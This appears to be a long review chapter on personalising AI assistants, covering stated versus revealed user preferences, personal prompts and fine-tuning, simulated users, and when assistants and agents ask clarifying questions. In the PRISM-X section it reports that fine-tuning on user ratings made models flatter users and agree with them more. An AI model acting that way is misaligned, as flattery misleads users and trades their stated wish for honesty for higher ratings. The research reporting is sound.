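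The text proxies did badly partly because most of them had little to do with what people perceived. Readers found responses with more numbers and names hardly more factual, and responses with more phrases like "consult a professional" no safer, but they did find longer responses more factual. Someone who sincerely puts factuality first might therefore rate a long, plain explanation highly, and because it contained few numbers, that rating would count as evidence against their stated priority.

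The match between stated priorities and model profiles also seems to be specific to individual qualities. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average $\gamma$ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. This check matters because people mostly found the same models factual, helpful and well written, with an average correlation of 0.92 between profiles. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, $\gamma$ was 0.29, still clearly above zero.

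But even the best figure, a $\gamma$ of 0.85, is small. It means that two people whose priorities for factuality differ by two standard deviations would differ by only 1.7 points in the credit they give a model for being one standard deviation more factual, while the gap between the best and worst ratings in a conversation was typically 52 points.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Of the twelve text features, length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey had no question about it. A response one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the message. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.1. But Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to stay within about 50 words, and the median response had 57. The ratings therefore mostly show a preference for longer answers among short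 ones, which is weak evidence about whether people would want a full page.

Some participants brought up length themselves in the written feedback that followed each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7 per cent of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length. Each standard deviation in these requests lowered the credit by 0.78 points, from an average of 5.6. The drop was 0.68 points when only requests from earlier conversations were counted, so people weren't simply describing ratings they had already given.

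By contrast, people's rankings of the seven qualities on the sliders did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. This is understandable, since "make it shorter" is much harder to misread than a word like "helpful".

However, requests made in a conversation had no detectable association with the weight given to length in that conversation, which is odd if they express what the person wanted there. Perhaps people ask for more detail when all four answers are too brief, in which case the request reflects the answers on offer more than any difference between them. The search also found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader identified. All of these people had already seen some responses when they commented on length. Chen and colleagues think direct questions about length are promising, but a new user who has seen no responses may not know what "short"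 will look like.

### Which explanation fits best

People's stated priorities matched their ratings better when the measure came closer to what people perceive, which is evidence that they had some insight into their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson found that people lacked such insight when explaining their choice of stockings. If a lack of insight were the main reason for a weak match here, the match should have stayed weak with every measure. It is harder to say how much insight people had, because PRISM contains too few ratings from each person.

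Chen and colleagues checked this by randomly splitting each participant's conversations in half and estimating from each half how much weight the participant gave to each feature. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations where people's weights really did differ, the correlation for length was still only 0.04, which implies a reliability of about 0.08 for all of a person's conversations together. Even if participants knew and reported exactly how much they cared about length, the expected correlation between their reports and the estimates would be at most $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28. A study of this size would therefore find poor self-insight even if people knew their own preferences well.

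Mismatched measurement explains the results better. Most text proxies had little connection with the perceptions they were meant to capture, and people's ratings matched their stated priorities once the researchers used perceptions instead. The proxies for good writing and for covering several viewpoints did correspond to what people perceived, yet people who prioritised those qualities didn't detectably favour responses that scored high on these proxies more than other people did. This fits the explanation less well, but the estimates are too imprecise for it to be a strong objection.

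The model profiles may have done better than the weighted text features because they were less noisy rather than because they were closer to what people meant by "factual". Each profile combines the impressions of many people, so most of the random error cancels out, whereas the weighted text features predicted new impressions poorly (correlations between 0.01 and 0.12). The difference between the two could also be due to chance.

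People's preferences also depended on the type of conversation. In conversations about controversial topics, length raised ratings by 1.7 points more than in those with no set theme, and refusals lowered them by 1.2 points less. Someone may accept an AI declining to take sides on abortion but be annoyed when it won't recommend a film. People can't express both preferences with a single slider, but this doesn't explain why one measure worked better than another on the same conversations.

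Given these data, mismatched measurement is the more likely explanation, and averaging probably contributed. Separating the two would require independent readers to judge how factual or safe each response was without knowing its ratings. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking people an abstract and a concrete question about the same thing before they see any responses, then comparing how well each answer predicts their ratings.

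### What personal information adds to a prediction

For an assistant, the practical question is whether knowing someone's priorities helps it choose a response they will like. Chen and colleagues built a model from everyone's ratings, and it correctly predicted which of two responses a person would prefer in 65.8 per cent of pairs. Then they added different kinds of personal information:

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
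|---|---|
| Add sliders, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Add sliders, matched with model profiles | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person had liked before | +0.13 |
| Use a better statistical method, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The better statistical method, which could capture more complicated patterns in everyone's ratings, gained one more correct prediction in 90 pairs. Personal details can make predictions worse because a model also learns coincidences from them, such as a few older participants happening to dislike lists.

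People differ in what they want, even though the gains were small. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. An assistant that always gave the longer answer would keep disappointing them, but a median of six conversations per person isn't enough to identify them. A question about length might be enough, but nobody in PRISM answered one at the start.

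Longer records seem to help more. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits, favourite genres and how much they valued things like original style or a gripping plot. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. Most passages were by human authors and some were by AI. Readers who saw the same pairs had very different tastes (average kappa 0.14). A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8 per cent accuracy, while a similar model trained on the majority's choices predicted the majority's preference with 67.7 per cent.

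That comparison is biased toward the personal model. Chung and colleagues tested it after each round of training and kept the round with the best score on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs per reader, some rounds will look good by luck. The majority's model had 200 test pairs at a time, so luck could raise its score much less.

The readers' own descriptions contained some relevant information, but combining them with the choices didn't reliably beat a model that used only one reader's choices. This too may be partly due to a mismatch between the question and the test. A 150-word passage can show a writer's style but not much of a plot, so a reader who cares most about gripping plots had few chances to act on that preference.

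### The same people almost two years later

Stated preferences for AI could also go out of date, especially as people get used to the technology. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about 22 months after the original study. The share of them using a language model daily had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent by 2025. Each participant saw the instructions they had once written for an imaginary AI, and 92 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences.

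The 92 per cent figure probably overstates how stable participants' wishes were. People shown their own words have a reason to stand by them, and agreeing takes less effort than working out what has changed. The same kind of question made the wishes of Dutch holders of advance directives look so stable. Participants might well have agreed with a stranger's instructions too, since people commonly asked for an AI that is factual, polite or clear, and such requests are hard to disagree with. Showing some of them a stranger's instructions would have provided a comparison for the 92 per cent, and asking participants to write new instructions before seeing their old ones would have been a proper retest.

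When participants could edit their text, 47 per cent did. At least 39 per cent of all participants must have agreed that the text still represented them and then changed it, even if everyone who hadn't agreed also made an edit. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but they averaged 121 characters among those who made any, and the original texts in PRISM averaged only 46 words. Some edits only tidied the wording, while others added exceptions, dropped a rule or introduced a new one.

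The researchers also compared the topics in the old and new texts. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 per cent of participants. But the new texts were edited or unchanged copies of the old ones, so most topics were bound to reappear.

### Personal prompts and personal training

The returning participants also compared four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Llama, an open model from Meta, and another used a personal prompt, a description of the user given to the model before it answers. For some participants, this prompt contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For the others, it also included the instructions they had written in 2023 and a profile that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had generated from their past conversations and ratings.

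The researchers fine-tuned the remaining two versions, training Llama further on pairs of responses in which a PRISM participant had preferred one to the other. The pooled version learned from all participants' preferences together. The personal version also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which determined whose preferences it followed.

| Version | Favourite after one response | Average rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama |
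|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | |
| Personal prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's preferences as well as one's own. Personal fine-tuning was only about 1.5 points better than pooled fine-tuning on a 100-point scale. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a better general model helped more than personal details did.

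Surprisingly, personal prompts did worse than no personal information. The average rating was 52 with demographics alone, 59 with the fuller prompt, and about 59 for ordinary Llama. Demographics alone therefore seem to have lowered ratings, while the fuller prompt seems to have made no difference. The fuller prompt's contents weren't always useful. In one example, a retired man's description of his preferences was about how people achieve more when they work together, which is little help in deciding how to answer him.

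Length affected this comparison too. Every version had instructions to answer in around 50 words, but first responses averaged 262 characters with a personal prompt, 306 from ordinary Llama and 355 after fine-tuning. The odds that people would choose a response rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompts no longer did significantly worse in people's choices and rankings, and the advantage of pooled fine-tuning shrank considerably, while personal fine-tuning kept a significant advantage. The models were small, and Kirk and colleagues expect the leading models to make better use of a prompt, so the result is a poor guide to what written preferences can do in a current assistant.

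Fine-tuning also made the models flatter and agree with users more, and act more like a friend. People rated responses with these traits higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. A person who wrote in 2023 that an AI should be honest and objective might be unhappy to learn that their ratings had helped to produce these traits. In that case, what they wrote may be a better guide to what they would endorse than their ratings are.

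### Asking people, profiling them and simulating them

Participants rated six ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep, and they preferred to be asked what they wanted. On a scale from 0 to 100, methods that used their own instructions or ratings averaged 74, while those that used demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions averaged 53. Written instructions scored highest, at about 76, and tracking people's expressions or eye movements with a camera scored lowest, at about 36. Chat history, at about 64, lost more points on comfort and control than on usefulness. However, the participants had twice volunteered to give researchers their opinions of AI, so they may like being asked more than most users do.

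Kirk and colleagues also checked how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, written instructions for an AI, and description of their values. This also tested how much those descriptions reveal about someone's choices.

After holding their own conversations, the simulated users as a group ranked the four versions in the same order as the real participants. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four versions. The simulated users were much less accurate at predicting individuals' favourites. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time after reading that person's actual conversations and 32 per cent of the time after holding its own, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

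One reason was that GPT-4o favoured versions listed earlier. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first version best 45 per cent of the time and the last only 7 per cent of the time. Real people ranked the version in each position best between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Because the versions were listed in random order, this bias cancelled out in the group averages, but not in individual rankings. The simulated users were also wordier and far more agreeable than the people they were imitating, and avoided subjects such as abortion that real participants had raised.

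GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better. But participants weren't fully consistent themselves. When they rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same session, their favourite was the same by both measures only 69 per cent of the time.

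## How many clarifying questions a chat assistant should ask

People rarely tell a chat assistant everything it needs to know. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary may not say whether they like museums, and the assistant can guess or ask. A guess inconveniences the user only if it is wrong, while a question always takes a little effort to answer, even when the assistant would have guessed right.

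In the PRISM studies, knowing more about a person hardly improved predictions, partly because guessing what most people like already works for most people. That guess fails people with unusual tastes, so the value of a question depends a good deal on whose interests count. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyzes this dependence with a small mathematical model.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

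In the model, a request leaves $n$ yes-or-no features open. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each person departs from their group's taste on any feature with a fixed probability. The assistant knows how common each taste is but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about $k$ features and guesses the rest. If $B$ of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

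so answering a question costs the user as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose a trip involves ten choices between a museum and a café. Museum lovers make up 70 per cent of users, café lovers make up the rest, and people depart from their group's taste 10 per cent of the time. An assistant that asks nothing plans ten museums. It gets nine choices right for the average museum lover and one for the average café lover:

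$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 1 = 6.6$$

If the assistant asks about one choice and plans the other nine to match, the answer identifies the right group 90 per cent of the time. Each of the nine guesses is then right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Getting the tenth choice right adds 1 to utility and asking about it subtracts 1, so the average utility is $9 \times 0.82 = 7.38$. The whole gain comes from the other nine, where the share of correct guesses rises from 66 to 82 per cent.

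| Questions | Museum lovers | Café lovers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 5.98 | 6.79 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

The second question makes things worse for both groups, especially café lovers. Their two answers conflict 18 per cent of the time, and the assistant then defaults to the majority's taste.

The first question makes users better off on average, but it leaves seven in ten worse off. Each museum lover loses 1.62 and each café lover gains 6.38. A company that tested both versions and kept the one most users preferred might therefore drop the question, despite the higher average.

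Answering a one-tap question is surely less of a burden than wasting an afternoon in a museum. If each question counts as 0.3 of a wrong guess, the averages for one, two and three questions are 8.08, 8.19 and 8.24, and a fourth question lowers the average. Three questions are then best, but the first still provides most of the gain.

Sometimes even one question isn't worth asking. If people departed from their group's taste 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, one answer would reveal so little about their other choices that asking, with the same burden as before, would lower the average from 5.8 to 5.2. Park, Donahue and Raghavan also show that with a 90 per cent majority and only six features, asking nothing is best on average, however closely people follow their group. Even if everyone followed it exactly, guessing would cause an average of 0.6 mistakes per person, which is less than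 the burden of a question. All of those mistakes would fall on the minority, who would get nothing they want.

### Counting the worst-off for more

To take such inequality into account, Park, Donahue and Raghavan replace the plain average with

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

When $\gamma = 0$, this is the sum of all users' utilities, and as $\gamma$ grows, the users who do worst count for more. The assistant may then hedge by planning some museums and some cafés when the user's preference is unclear.

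As $\gamma$ grows and the assistant becomes fairer, the best number of questions in the model rises at first if people follow their group's taste closely, but eventually falls back to zero. A user for whom every guess is wrong ends up with a utility of zero, however many questions they answered, and leaving more to guesswork makes it less likely that every guess fails. This result comes from assuming that a question lowers utility exactly as much as a mistake does, and it is hardly a good reason for a real assistant to stop asking.

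The empirical test uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Park, Donahue and Raghavan counted each person as liking their top two and not the other eight, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average utility. The best number was nine with $\gamma = 5$ and all ten with $\gamma = 10$.

Those larger numbers depend on the software's having filled in the blanks with the most likely answers. Everyone in the data likes exactly two of the ten kinds. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed that people like none of them would make two mistakes per person, for a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions gives everyone 7. Each approach gives everyone the same utility, so even someone who cares a great deal about equality should prefer asking nothing. That guess would be useless for ordering dinner, but the aim of the test was to identify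 preferences. The test does support the more modest claim that a few questions can be worth asking when the data reflect real tastes.

### Wrong answers and tired users

The model assumes that every answer is true. If a share $e$ of answers are the opposite of what the person wants, each one does damage twice. The assistant gets that choice wrong, and it is also more likely to put the user in the wrong group. In the trip example, average utility after one question becomes

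$$10 - 1 - \big[e + 9\,(0.18 + 0.64e)\big] = 7.38 - 6.76e$$

This is better than guessing (6.6) only if fewer than about 11.5 per cent of answers are wrong.

People's actual error rates can be above or below that threshold. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed crowdworkers a product from Amazon, hid it, and had them find it again by saying whether various terms were relevant to it. They could answer yes, no or not sure. For 53 of them, the software ignored wrong answers and used the correct ones, and 17.3 per cent of their answers were wrong. For another 48, it used all their answers, right or wrong, and 12.2 per cent were wrong. But in a similar study, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), only 1.5 per cent of answers were wrong.

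At an error rate of 17.3 per cent, one question about the trip would lower the average to 6.2, and at 1.5 per cent it would raise it to 7.3. Café lovers do far better with the question in both cases, since they start from 1. So the higher error rate can remove the average benefit of asking even though the minority still benefits.

The wording of the questions probably caused many of the mistakes. Zou and colleagues found that participants answered a few questions wrong almost every time. It isn't obvious, for example, whether "travel" is relevant to a backpack. The participants also had a specific product in mind and had just read its description, so users with only a vague idea of what they want may find such questions harder.

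Wrong answers also wore people out:

| | Software used correct answers | Software used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People seem willing to answer quite a few questions as long as answering brings them closer to what they want. Participants took a median of four or five seconds per question and got 16 updated suggestions after every answer, so they could see their progress. They were also paid $2.50 to take part, and people using a free chat assistant would probably give up sooner.

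### Whether models know when to ask

A request can have several possible meanings and still not need a clarifying question. "She's from Boston," for example, hardly ever refers to Boston, Georgia. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether a model can identify which of its answers a question would improve. A question helps only if the user's meaning is in real doubt and the model can answer correctly once that doubt is resolved. The models tested were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so the scores are dated, but the design separates the decision to ask from the skill of asking, because another model, which could see all the possible meanings, wrote the clarifying questions and the users' replies.

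Giving GPT-3 a clarification for every factual question raised its accuracy from 51.8 to 61.8 per cent on the meanings people were likely to have in mind, and from 22.7 to 40.8 per cent when every possible meaning counted equally. The second gain is larger because equal counting gives more weight to rare meanings, which a guess gets wrong. The café lovers gained most from a question for the same reason.

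The models were poor at choosing when to ask. Zhang and Choi's method had the model generate ten possible replies to a clarifying question, and treated the request as unclear if the replies differed in meaning. At best, asking a question on 30 per cent of requests captured 49 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 30 per cent if the requests were chosen at random. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at picking out the right requests.

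Users in that test always gave a clear reply. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, simulated less helpful ones. They took 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and had language models write replies from six types of user, which made 6,120 conversations. After a precise reply or a refusal to say more, the model under test should answer the request. After a vague, contradictory, off-topic or factually wrong reply, it should ask again. The table shows how often five of the ten models made the right choice at that point, with the average covering all six types:

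| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 39.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

A model that always asked another question would average 67 per cent, because that is the right choice for four of the six types. Most of these scores look less impressive by comparison. OpenAI's o3, for example, averaged 64 per cent.

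Claude and Gemini more often asked too many questions here than too few, although the small Qwen model fit Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models ask too little. Claude asked again after 63 per cent of precise replies, and Gemini did so after 85 per cent of refusals. A user who says "just give me an answer" has good reason to be annoyed by another question. Claude also asked too little at the start, questioning only about three quarters of the opening messages even though all of them were unclear.

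The sharp fall in accuracy that the study also reports, from the first decision to the second, seems to come mostly from the scoring. The second-turn score apparently requires both decisions to be right, so it would be lower even if the model were equally good at both. Claude made the right choice 75.1 per cent of the time at first and 74.8 per cent after the user's reply. Multiplying these gives 56 per cent, almost exactly its reported second-turn score of 56.3, and the other models' scores fit the same pattern.

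Inferring the user's type seems to help models. Luo and colleagues built a system that does this before deciding whether to ask a question, and it raised a small Llama model's average from 71 to 88 per cent. However, the system chose from the same six types used to generate the simulated users. Real people don't fall into six fixed types, and the same person may be precise about dates but vague about money.

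*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole conversation, which is closer to the trade-off in the two-group model. The assistant earns 1 point for identifying what a simulated user means. It loses a little for every word it writes and more for questions that don't narrow down the meaning. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they identified the meaning and how well they chose when to stop. But the score penalizes the assistant's words rather than the user's effort, so "What's your budget?" loses few points even if the user has to spend an evening going through bank statements to answer it.

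More questions don't guarantee better results in longer tasks either. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude but succeeded in 3 per cent of sessions, while Claude succeeded in 11 per cent.

### Better questions, or longer ones

If each question burdens the user, it makes sense to ask good ones. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared questions written by language models with questions written by people for the same unclear search queries. The most successful method had GPT-4 write many candidates with varying amounts of randomness, then kept the ten it scored highest for relevance and for how much they would clarify the query.

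Thirty crowdworkers ranked questions from five sources, 200 from each, by how helpful they seemed. GPT-4's filtered questions came first, and the human-written ones came last, with an average rank of about 4 out of 5. Three GPT-4o judges also rated GPT-4's questions more useful than the human ones, at 8.4 out of 10 versus 4.2. When a language model played the user and answered the questions, the models' questions also helped a search engine find better documents in most comparisons.

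GPT-4's questions were longer than the human ones, averaging 16 words compared with 10, and harder to read. About 73 per cent of them offered several options, while 81 per cent of the human questions asked for a yes or no. The system can often learn more from a choice of options, since "no" to "Do you want to buy a teddy bear?" leaves open what the person does want. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that search users were more satisfied with clarifying questions that came with three to five possible answers than with those that came with two.

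In Siro and colleagues' study, crowdworkers judged which questions looked helpful, but nobody had to answer a question about something they were really looking for. A long question with thoughtful options may be less appealing to answer on a phone than it looks. The simulated user also didn't model boredom. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can write informative questions, but it doesn't show that people would rather answer them.

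### Two questions or none

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of clarifying questions on 180 people. Each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York, with an assistant that gave prepared answers of about 200 words. Half first answered two questions, each with two options, and the assistant's answer matched their choices. For the others, the assistant picked between the same options at random.

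People who had answered questions felt better understood than those who had not (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). They asked for changes to suit their preferences after 11 per cent of the assistant's responses, compared with 19 per cent in the other group. Only 17 per cent agreed that answering the questions took extra effort.

The comparison somewhat favors asking questions, because a real assistant would guess what most people want instead of picking at random. Better guesses would probably have narrowed the gap in satisfaction.

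Answering questions also made people more likely to accept faulty answers. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. People who had answered questions accepted 52 per cent of these unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They accepted more of the correct answers too, so they weren't simply worse at telling the two apart. They spent less time reading and felt less need to double-check.

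People accepted 60 per cent of answers with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent of answers with a mistake elsewhere. For example, a user might say they would rather install a lock themselves, and the assistant might recommend one that they could install but that would arrive a week after the deadline. People may have assumed that because the assistant had respected their preference, it had also checked the date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should more thoroughly check the parts of an answer that relate to the questions they asked, which seems better than asking fewer questions.

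### A checklist or one question at a time

An assistant with several questions can ask them all at once. Fu and Du (2025) recommend this in *First Ask Then Answer*. They prompt the model to think like an expert in the field and list whatever information is missing. Someone who asks how to plan for retirement would get questions about their age, savings, income, dependants, health cover, attitude to risk and where they hope to live. Fu and Du argue that a single list keeps the conversation short and lets people consider how their answers fit together. For example, someone who sees questions about savings and retirement age together may realise that they can't retire at 55.

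Answers based on this method scored about 40 per cent higher than answers to the original request. This suggests that the extra information helps, but it doesn't show that a list is the best way to get it, because the comparison didn't include an assistant that asked the same questions one by one.

An assistant that asks questions one at a time can skip needless ones, as an adaptive questionnaire does. In the trip example, where each question lowers utility by 0.3, the best fixed list has three questions and gives an average utility of 8.24. An assistant that asks a second question only if the first answer suggests a café lover does slightly better, averaging 8.30 with just 1.34 questions. If the first answer favours museums, a second question would be pointless because the assistant would plan museums whatever the reply.

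But the difference of 0.06 is tiny, and a few seconds' wait between questions could cancel it out. The choice probably matters little for two or three simple questions, and more for a list as long as the retirement one.

### Showing a draft instead

The assistant can also skip the questions, produce a draft and let the user object. People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe in advance what they want, especially if they hadn't thought about it. A draft also saves most users from answering questions, since only those who dislike it need to respond.

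The two-group model can be extended to show how much this might be worth. Suppose the assistant plans ten museums, and a café lover who objects says "too many museums", at the cost of one question. The assistant now knows the group and gets nine of the ten choices right, so this user ends up with 8, while museum lovers keep their 9. If a share $s$ of café lovers speak up, the average is

$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3\,\big[8s + 1 \times (1 - s)\big] = 6.6 + 2.1s$$

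This beats the 7.38 from asking one question if at least 37 per cent of café lovers object. But at 37 per cent, café lovers average only 3.6, about half of what they would get if the assistant asked. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reading a bad draft.

People may not object very often, so silence about a draft is weak evidence that it is what they wanted. In the group that Zheng and colleagues didn't question, the assistant chose at random between two options on each of three matters. At least one choice should have differed from the person's own in seven answers out of eight, yet people asked for a change of preference after only 19 per cent of answers. Perhaps they didn't much mind, especially as they would never use the lock or stay in the hotel. But patients given directives about their own care were also strongly influenced when an option was already ticked.

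Drafts don't necessarily save time either. People who got an answer straight away spent about 160 seconds reading and assessing it, compared with about 115 seconds for those who had answered two questions first. The questions would save time overall if each took less than about 23 seconds to answer, although people saved some of the reading time by skipping checks they should have done.

A draft makes most sense when it is quick to read and easy to change, as with a short email, and least sense when acting on a wrong guess would be irreversible, as with the non-refundable flight from Melbourne.

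## When an AI agent should ask during a long task

An AI agent working alone can take dozens of steps based on a wrong guess before anyone notices. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers imagine an agent that spends 30 steps on the wrong table because the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. If a chat assistant made the same mistake, only one answer would be wrong, and the user would see it right away.

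As a rough rule, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,w > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that its guess is right, $w$ is the number of steps a wrong guess would waste, and $c$ is the burden of the question, measured in steps. Suppose an interruption is as bad as three wasted steps. With 30 steps at stake, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90 per cent sure. With six at stake, 50 per cent is enough. Mistakes that nobody can undo, such as an email to the wrong client, call for more certainty than the rule suggests.

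The rule favours asking at the start, when all the work is still to be done, but the agent may not yet know what to ask.

### Gaps that appear once work has begun

A user might ask for the schools with the best overall rating. The request looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names, any of which could be the overall rating. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each built around three to five gaps like this one. The agent can ask a simulated colleague who knows the missing details.

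On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description. Contradictions were the easiest to notice without exploring, since both conflicting statements were often in the description. The researchers chose gaps that become apparent during the work, so the experiment shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

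*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded conversations between freelance programmers and their clients about software jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Of the important requirements missing from the client's first request, an average of 69 per cent came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps don't show when the programmers started coding, but most of the missing requirements seem to have come up fairly early, though a substantial minority did not.

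### The same information at different times

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful. They gave an agent 84 tasks with missing information, then supplied that information partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the same model needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing information. With three or four models per task and three attempts each, there were over 6,000 runs.

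The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools, SWE-Bench Pro has them repair real programs, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro. A missing goal might be the format of the result, and a missing input might be the location of the data.

| When the information came | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
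|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. By 70 per cent, learning it was no better than never learning it. Gulati and colleagues explain that the goal shapes nearly every later step. In one task that didn't specify a format, the models assumed JSON when the user wanted CSV. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps, and by 90 per cent all three had finished in the wrong format. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records, by contrast,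 can often find it by searching the database.

By the halfway point, missing goals and missing inputs had lost nearly the same share of their value. Supplying the goal then still gave 10 per cent of its possible benefit (0.04 out of 0.40), and supplying the input gave about 13 per cent (0.03 out of 0.24). The researchers conclude that missing inputs lose their value more slowly. The success rate did fall more gently for inputs, but they also had less value to lose.

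The paper's abstract also overstates its results. It says that learning the goal loses nearly all its value right after the 10 per cent mark, but a quarter of the benefit remained at 30 per cent. It also says that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. But on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90 per cent mark succeeded in 71 per cent of cases, against 46 per cent for those that never learned it. They gained about two thirds of the possible benefit, even though the work was supposedly almost finished.

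Some of the contrast between the benchmarks comes from how the researchers counted steps. MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 steps, so "10 per cent" nearly always meant after the first step. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one step, so all five messages arrived at the same moment and timing couldn't matter.

The samples are also small. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from 18 task-model combinations, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is from 14 successes to 9. On TheAgentCompany, where agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The results therefore support settling what to produce before starting, but they don't establish a deadline for asking that holds across tasks.

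### When agents choose to ask

In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let the models decide whether to ask questions. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the model to ask for it. Even with that instruction, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in any of its sessions, while GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52 per cent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent.

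On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a session and Claude 50 per cent, which the researchers consider far too late for questions about the goal. But the evidence that these questions need to come early is mostly from MCP-Atlas, and on TheAgentCompany early information about the goal didn't help. The percentages are also relative to each session's length, so a question at the second of four steps counts as halfway.

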